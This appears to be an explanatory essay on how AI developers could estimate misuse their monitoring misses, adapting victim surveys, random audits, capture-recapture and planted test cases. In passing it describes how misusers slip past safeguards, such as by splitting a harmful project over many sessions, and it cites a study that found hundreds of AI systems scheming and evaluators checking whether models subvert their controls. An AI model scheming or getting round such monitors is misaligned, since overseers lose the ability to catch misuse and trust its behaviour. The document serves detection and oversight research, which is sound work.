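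It is unclear how much uplift Claude gave the engineers. They gave it work that would otherwise have needed skilled programmers, and when their rocket test apparently failed, they asked Claude why within hours. But they already had expertise and hardware, and Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon. The failed launch proves little either way, since without Claude they might have taken another year to reach a launch. They had also built simulation tools that work without Claude, so they may have kept some of the benefit after Anthropic banned them.

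If the uplift was material, the case shows that Anthropic released a model with a dangerous ability it hadn't measured. The published evidence makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Anthropic has since added classifiers for weapons development, so a similar case next year would be easier to judge because there would be a safeguard meant to stop it.

### Are there more errors than cases?

Most known cases of misuse contradict no evaluation, so the number of known cases may not understate the number of evaluation errors, though people who worry about undetected misuse sometimes argue that it must. A scammer who has a chatbot translate messages is misusing it, but no evaluator has claimed that chatbots can't translate. Much of the hacking that Anthropic has found also contradicts no evaluation. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, its policy on catastrophic risks had no formal threshold for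 hacking ability, so hacking with that model couldn't show that Anthropic had wrongly placed it below one.

A broad search for suspicious activity makes the number of misuse cases an even worse measure of the number of evaluation errors. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Adding all 35 to a list of misuse cases would lengthen the list without necessarily revealing any evaluation errors.

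The table compares two developers, with invented numbers. Each has made 12 evaluation misses.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected cases of misuse | 60 | 3 |
| Detected cases that contradict an evaluation | 5 | 1 |
| Confirmed misses | 2 | 1 |
| Actual misses | 12 | 12 |

Developer A has detected five cases of misuse for every evaluation error it has made, while Developer B has detected only one for every four errors. The number of detected cases can therefore be higher or lower than the number of errors, and nobody can tell which without already knowing how many errors there were. Four of the five cases that contradict A's evaluations exploited the same weakness, so together they confirm only one miss.

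The number of confirmed misses is almost certainly below the true number for both developers. A developer could in principle find every one of its misses, but a miss can go unnoticed at many steps.

This is true only if the confirmations are correct. If reviewers are too quick to decide that uplift was material, they will count misses that never happened, and the total could exceed the true number. An outsider who wants to embarrass a developer might make that mistake, while a developer judging its own models is more likely to make the opposite one.

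By this standard, none of the five biology cases is a confirmed miss, and neither is the Yemen case. The Yemen case is a plausible miss, and the orthopoxvirus grant could become one if specialists graded it. The clearest error that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 was the eleven-month gap during which its biology filters did not run on contractors' conversations. A tally based only on misuse cases would leave out this error because it didn't come from one.

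### What evaluators would have to write down

Many published judgements are too vague for any later case to contradict. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. It also said, according to a news story on Webull, that its existing arguments would probably still have supported "very low". A reader can't tell which incidents would contradict a rating of "very low". Ratings of misuse risk have the same weakness, although the incidents in these tests involved the models' own behaviour and not misuse.

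A later case of misuse would count as a test of an evaluation only if the evaluators had described in advance something they expected not to happen. The examples on the right are invented.

| What Anthropic has published | What a later case could contradict |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 can't functionally substitute for a world-leading specialist in making new weapons | Given a day and no corrections from an expert, Opus 5 will not write a virology research plan that two out of three outside specialists rate 4 out of 4 |
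| On Claude.ai, 98.54% of Opus 5's responses to harmful requests are harmless | When users split a harmful project over five or more sessions, Opus 5 will still refuse or get blocked often enough that fewer than 1 in 10 projects are completed |
| Opus 5 cards contain no result for missile guidance | We have not tested missile guidance, and nobody should read our silence as reassurance |

If the first prediction had been on file, specialists could have graded the orthopoxvirus application and reported whether it counted against the model. The third row contains no prediction, but it would stop a developer from later treating a harm it hadn't tested for as one it had ruled out.

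The prediction also has to specify which users it covers. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 would give limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons. A professional virologist could get a great deal of help from Sonnet 5 without contradicting that judgement. Leaving out the user can make two judgements about the same model look inconsistent. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold, which concerned people with basic training. In September 2026, it wrote that tests had clearly shown Opus 4 to be well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Both may be true, because experts and beginners need different kinds of help. A case of misuse therefore has to be compared with the judgement about that type of user.

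Evaluators would also need to record whether "no material uplift" means no more help than a search engine provides or no more than the best open-weight model provides. If a developer hasn't chosen between these baselines before a case of misuse appears, it can pick whichever one makes the evaluation look right.

Each prediction needs a model version, a list of the safeguards that were on, a date for checking it, and someone other than the evaluators to decide whether a case contradicts it. If the developer changes a threshold, as Anthropic did for new weapons, it should also keep judging old models by the old wording. Otherwise, an evaluation that was wrong under the old wording can become right under the new wording even though no one corrected it.

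Developers can fairly object that publishing all this would help attackers, since it would show what a model can't do and how many sessions it takes to get past the safeguards. They could instead give the full predictions to outside reviewers and tell the public only whether each one had failed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already has sections on external review of its Risk Reports and on redactions.

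A developer could also avoid being proved wrong by making only predictions that are very unlikely to fail. "No one will use this model to kill a million people" will probably hold for years whether or not the evaluators understand the model. They would learn much more from predicting smaller and more frequent events, such as how many banned users return within a month, or how often specialists find that a model did something its evaluators had said it couldn't. Weather forecasters improve because they can check their forecasts every day.

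## Ways to estimate the misuse that was not detected

To check a prediction of how many banned users will return, a developer has to count the returning users it recognises and estimate how many came back unnoticed. Criminologists, tax officials and economists have estimated hidden offences for decades, and AI developers could adapt most of their methods. These methods all need evidence besides the number of detected cases, because that number is compatible with almost any total.

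### Asking victims and offenders

Criminologists call the offences that never enter the records the dark figure of crime. Albert Biderman and Albert Reiss, in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (1967), discussed the then-new method of uncovering some of these offences by asking people whether they had been victims of crime. Researchers had just surveyed 10,000 American households for a presidential commission. The answers implied about three times as many burglaries as the police statistics showed, more than twice as many serious assaults, and about 50% more robberies.

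The United States now runs a survey like this all the time. In recent years, victims have said that the police learned of fewer than half of violent crimes and about a third of property crimes.

People also leave crimes out when they answer surveys. In a San Jose test in the early 1970s, interviewers questioned people whom police files listed as recent victims. About three quarters mentioned the crime, but the share was around 90% for burglary and under half for assault. Biderman and Reiss had warned that people who look for crime in a new way will find a different selection of crimes.

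Victims surveyed about AI misuse could describe a scam but usually couldn't tell whether AI wrote the messages. The customers of the Chinese dating apps, for example, thought they were talking to real people. Researchers could get around this by asking victims for the messages and having developers search their records for the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 victims hand over messages and a developer finds 100 of the scams in its records. If it had already banned the accounts behind 30 of those, its detection rate for scams of this kind would be about 30%.

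A developer could search its stored conversations for the text of scams that victims report in a survey, but it would need to have kept the conversations long enough, and the search would miss scammers who rewrote the model's text. The survey can at least include harm done with open-weight models, which no developer's records contain.

Researchers can also survey people about their own misuse without exposing those who admit to it. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone. If 10% of people have committed the offence, about 55% will say yes, and researchers can calculate the first figure from the second. But the coin tosses add a lot of noise. With 10,000 respondents, the estimate could easily be off by 2 percentage points in either direction. That would be precise enough to measure how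 many students cheat with chatbots, but too imprecise for an offence that one user in a thousand commits.

### Random audits

Tax authorities mostly audit returns that look suspicious, so those audits reveal little about cheating on returns that look fine. To measure cheating overall, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also audits returns at random. From the 1960s to the 1980s, it checked about 50,000 returns line by line every few years. A less intrusive program replaced these audits, starting with about 45,000 returns for 2001. The IRS also uses the results to improve the formula that selects suspicious returns, since random audits find cheating on returns that the old formula would not have selected.

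Even careful tax auditors miss some unreported income. From a study of 1976 returns, the IRS estimated that for every dollar of unreported income its examiners found without help from outside documents, they missed another $2.28. For years, it therefore multiplied the amount they found this way by 3.28 to estimate the total.

A developer could pick accounts at random and investigate each one as thoroughly as if it were suspected of misuse. This would probably work less well than random tax audits, because serious AI misuse is presumably much rarer than misreported taxes. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, 1,000 random audits would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

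Random audits would find more misusers if they sampled only from a risky group. Suppose 2% of new accounts that connect through known proxy networks belong to misusers. A random audit of 1,000 of these accounts would include about 20 misusers, and if monitoring had already flagged 5 of them, its detection rate for the group would be about 25%. The rate could be different for misusers whose accounts look ordinary.

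### Reading conversations at random

Reading single conversations takes much less time than auditing whole accounts. If reviewers read 10,000 random conversations and find no misuse, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%. In a billion conversations, that limit still allows up to 300,000 cases. To lower the limit to one in a million, reviewers would have to read 3 million conversations and find no misuse. At two minutes each, that would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

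If reviewers recognise only a quarter of the cases they read, the limit after 10,000 conversations rises from 0.03% to 0.12%, or 1.2 million in a billion. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, but it can't recognise misuse that isn't visible in the text. Most of the Moscow procurement manager's emails, for example, would have looked like ordinary business.

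A developer can read a larger share of the conversations that a classifier scores as slightly suspicious, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 10 million of a billion conversations get a raised score, and reviewers read 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the rest. If they find 50 cases in the suspicious group and none in the other, the suspicious group contains an estimated 100,000 cases. But the 95% upper limit on the misuse rate in the other 990 million conversations is about 0.06%, so they could contain almost 600,000 more. Reading more suspicious conversations does little to narrow the uncertainty about misuse that doesn't look suspicious.

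Random sampling can also help estimate how much misuse is of a kind nobody has seen. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) describes such a method for software bugs. Testers divide the number of bugs that users have encountered exactly once by the total number of encounters with bugs. On average, the result is at least as high as the chance that the next encounter will involve a bug nobody has seen before. If a random sample contained 500 cases of misuse, and 15 of them each used a method that appeared in no other case, the chance that the next case would use a new method would be about 3% or less. Published cases are unsuitable for this calculation because developers choose them for their novelty.

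### Comparing reviewers

Random samples become more informative when different people review them. Jonathan Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, proposed estimating the offence rate and the detection rate together. A violation enters the records only if somebody commits it and an inspector notices, so

P(recorded violation) = P(violation) × P(detection, given a violation)

Feinstein's method models the probability that someone cheats separately from the probability that the cheating is detected. For example, a taxpayer's type of income may affect whether they cheat, while the examiner's experience affects only whether it is detected.

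Suppose a developer assigns similar accounts at random to two teams of analysts. One team finds misuse in 6 accounts per 1,000 and the other in 3. Because the assignment was random, the true rate should be about the same for both, so the second team probably catches half as much misuse as the first. But the developer still can't tell how much the first team misses. The true rate is 0.6% if that team catches everything and 1.2% if it catches half.

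To get the actual rates from the ratio, the statistician must also assume, for example, that the best examiners catch nearly everything or that the probabilities follow a particular curve. The final estimate can depend heavily on that assumption. The comparison between teams would still be useful by itself, and to make it, a developer would need only to assign cases at random and record which accounts its analysts cleared.

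### When scrutiny suddenly increases

Another way to estimate a detection rate is to study a period when scrutiny suddenly increased. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron. Its other clients had to hire new auditors, and regulators and journalists also examined them closely. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used this extra scrutiny in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected.

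Suppose investigators expose fraud at 6% of Andersen's former clients, which faced intense scrutiny, and at 2% of similar companies with other auditors, which faced normal scrutiny. If fraud was equally common in both groups, normal scrutiny catches a third of the fraud that intense scrutiny catches. It catches less than a third of all fraud if intense scrutiny also misses some.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They estimated that around 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud each year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The main weakness is the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, some of the extra fraud found among them reflects that difference, and the normal detection rate is higher than a third.

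A developer can estimate how much misuse its old detector missed by running a new detector on the same past traffic. If the old detector caught 40 misusers in a month, and the new one finds those 40 and another 80, the old one caught at most a third. This comparison doesn't require assuming that two groups of users are equally honest, because both detectors are run on the same traffic.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models let the company see activity that zero-retention customers had previously kept out of its records, but misusers could read about the rule and move elsewhere. Old traffic is a much closer match to the original study, because misusers cannot change it, just as Andersen's clients could not undo frauds they had already committed. However, the rule gives Anthropic only 30 days of old traffic from those customers.

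### Two overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. Software engineers have used the same method on bugs. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces this use to work by Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects that each inspector found as a separate catch.

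Suppose one AI developer has a list of 40 malicious actors and another has a list of 30, and 6 actors are on both. The second developer caught 6 of the first one's 40, or 15%. If it catches 15% of all malicious actors, its 30 must come from a total of 200. As a formula:

N = n1 × n2 / m = 40 × 30 / 6 = 200

The two lists contain 64 different actors, so 136 would be on neither. That estimate is very uncertain because so few actors appear on both lists. Chapman's version of the formula, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, corrects for small numbers and gives about 181 actors in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 80 to 280.

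The interval also assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an actor's chance of being on the other. For AI misuse, that assumption is likely to fail in several ways.

| What happens | True total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The first developer tips off the second about 6 actors it would have missed | 200 | 40 × 36 / 12 = 120 |
| Another 800 actors are so careful that neither developer ever catches them | 1,000 | 40 × 30 / 6 = 200 |
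| 50 actors use both services, 75 use only the first and 75 only the second, and each developer catches 40% of its own | 200 | 50 × 50 / 8 = 313 |

Tips between developers create matches that don't reflect independent detection, so the estimate comes out too low. Careful actors also make it too low, and in the second row nothing in the lists would show that 800 people are missing. Actors who use only one service make it too high, because they can't produce a match however good the monitoring is.

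Wrong entries can distort the estimate too. If 10 of the 30 actors on the second list are people the developer banned by mistake, they won't match anyone on the first list, and the formula gives 200 when it should give 133.

Developers would also have to agree on what counts as one actor. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported people who appeared to be taking part in North Korea's IT-worker scheme, in which workers use false identities to get remote jobs at Western companies. Counting the whole scheme as one actor gives one match, but counting each worker separately could give several matches or none, and the public reports don't show which. With lists this short, finding five matches instead of six would raise the estimate from 200 to 240.

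Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method where the true total was known. Theodoro replayed AI agents' recorded actions while several logs lost some of the records, then used the method to estimate how many actions there had been. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, not counting another 23 that Theodoro set aside for technical problems. Without a separate record of what the agents had changed by the end, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277. For AI misuse, this suggests comparing a developer's list with a list of harms from police or insurers, and not just with another developer's list.

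Theodoro also found that the method can fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, which is somewhat like careful criminals evading every developer. The interval then contained the true value only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. In another simulation, matching records by what an action did, instead of by an exact ID, cut the success rate from about 95% to 40%. Developers who compare aliases and habits would be using this less reliable kind of matching.

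Developers could publish a range instead of a single number. If being caught by one developer triples the odds of being caught by the other, the estimated number of actors on neither list rises from 136 to 408, and the total from 200 to 472. Readers could then see how much the estimate depends on the assumed link between the two developers' detections, which nobody can check from the lists alone. This would require each developer to record which actors it had found before anyone tipped it off. A neutral organisation could then match the lists using scrambled identifiers, so that neither company saw the other's users.

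### Planting test cases

A developer can measure its detection rate directly by having testers misuse its service and counting how many get caught. Airports do this with undercover staff. In 2015, ABC News reported that testers had carried mock weapons and explosives past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts.

If a developer knows how often its detector is right, it can correct the raw number of flags. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978, for medical screening tests. It uses the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of misusers it flags, and its specificity, the share of innocent users it leaves alone:

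true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the detector flags 0.3% of accounts, its specificity is 99.8%, and testers find that its sensitivity is 25%. The true rate is then 0.001 / 0.248, or about 0.4%. For a million accounts, the numbers look like this:

| | Misusers | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,008 | 1,992 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,024 | 993,976 | 997,000 |
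| Total | 4,032 | 995,968 | 1,000,000 |

The true rate of misuse isn't much higher than the flagged rate, but only because two errors happen to mostly offset each other. Two thirds of the flagged users are innocent, which raises the flagged rate, and three quarters of the misusers are not flagged, which lowers it.

Small errors in the specificity change the formula's result greatly. If the specificity is actually 99.9%, the true rate is 0.8%, twice the original estimate. If it is 99.7%, innocent users account for every flag and the estimated rate is zero. Developers can avoid this problem by investigating the flagged accounts. If analysts confirm 1,008 misusers among the 3,000, they can divide that by the sensitivity of 25% and estimate 4,032 misusers in total without knowing the specificity.

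They would still need the detector's true sensitivity, which planted cases probably overstate. Testers tend to imitate misuse that the developer already knows about and built its detectors to catch. A tester may work for an afternoon from a new account, while a real attacker might spend weeks on a stolen one and change tactics after each ban. Planting many cases can also make human reviewers more alert, as Wolfe's experiment suggests. If the detector catches 25% of planted cases but only 5% of real misusers, the 1,008 confirmed misusers imply a total of about 20,000, instead of the 4,000 estimated from planted cases.

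Developers could make the test harder by replaying real operations that they failed to notice at first. Anthropic could do this with the Mexican government breach if its monitoring did miss the attackers and it hasn't already trained its detectors on the case. A test of only past misses would probably make the detector look worse than it is, so using both kinds of test would give a more believable range.

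### What developers have counted so far

Anthropic's sweep of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions is the closest thing to a published search for missed cases. It found roughly 35 research projects, some of which could have both peaceful and harmful uses.

This was a targeted search, so nobody can scale its results up to all of Anthropic's users. It covered only activity that the company could link to these institutions, so it would have missed a laboratory that hid its identity well. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts it searched or how many of the 35 projects were worrying. Multiplying by 12 to get a yearly figure would also be wrong, because a project that lasts six months would be counted six times.

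Anthropic could also use the sweep to estimate its detection rate, by checking how many of the worrying projects its routine monitoring had already flagged. If it had flagged 2 of 10, that would suggest a rate of about 20% for this kind of user, though with a wide margin of error.

Nobody seems to have published a detection rate for malicious users of any major chatbot. Developers can estimate how common some other things are. For example, in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. This is easier than counting misusers, because people in distress usually aren't trying to fool a classifier.

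Social media companies have gone further, and their experience shows why the choice of figure matters. In 2020, Facebook began publishing an estimate, from random samples, of how often users saw hate speech, which was 10 or 11 views in every 10,000. The company also reported that, of the hate speech it removed, it had found about 95% before any user complained. A year later, the whistleblower Frances Haugen released internal documents, including an estimate that Facebook acted on only 3 to 5% of hate speech. Both percentages can be true, because the 95% counts only hate speech that Facebook removed. An AI developer that reports what share of its known misuse cases it found by itself is giving a figure like the 95%, which people may easily mistake for the share of all misuse that it caught.

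### Who could do the work

Developers already have the records and staff to run most of these studies. But a low detection rate would embarrass them, and people would find it hard to believe a high one without outside checks.

Outsiders can do some research without a developer's cooperation. *Scheming in the wild* collected more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and found 698 incidents of AI systems scheming or behaving in related ways. This worked because users annoyed with an AI system like to post about it. Scammers have no reason to post their chats, so studies of misuse mostly need the developer's help.

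Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside assessors access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and said that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. Such access could in principle extend to misuse records, but the detailed study METR published in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR's team says it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative.

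OpenAI's arrangement is narrower because its first assessments leave out what customers do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying that they focus on models "during training and internal use". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

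METR's work at OpenAI comes closest to what a study of misuse would need. Its staff will search the records of a large training run for bad behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. They have already helped stress-test a monitor. Someone could use much the same methods to look for misuse by customers, but nobody has announced plans to do so.

The limits on the assessors' access would matter more if the assessors studied detection rates. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot's access as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Apollo says OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That rule would suit a study of detection rates quite well, because the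 assessors could publish the rate and keep the methods secret, although a very low rate might encourage some attackers.

Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute could also do this work, and might find it easier to combine developers' records with police records. The European Union already lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms, which sets a precedent for giving academics access under strict conditions.

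### The cost to privacy

Almost everyone whose conversation is randomly sampled will be innocent. Many people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal problems, and some would be horrified to learn that a stranger had read those conversations, even for a good cause. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would expose thousands of people and show only that misuse is below 0.03%, which may not be worth it.

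*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI already pays contractors to read real chats, and that Europe's top court has ruled that the company collecting the data must tell users. A developer that gave conversations to outside assessors would probably have to tell its users too. Removing names helps, but a long conversation about someone's job and family can still identify them.

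An AI reviewer could read the sample first and pass only suspicious conversations to a person. That would protect most users' privacy, but any misuse the AI failed to recognise would stay hidden, so the developer would have to measure how much it misses. Systems that keep content from the developer altogether have the same problem. With Private Safety Processing, for example, OpenAI can't read the conversations that produced no safety signal to check for missed misuse.

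Planted cases avoid most of this privacy problem because the testers write the conversations themselves. They would even work on a service that keeps no customer data, since the testers know what they sent and can check whether it set off an alarm. Matching two lists of banned actors also exposes far fewer people than random sampling does. It would make sense for developers to start with planted cases, even though the results may make their detection look better than it is, and to read random conversations only from groups where they have good reason to expect misuse.
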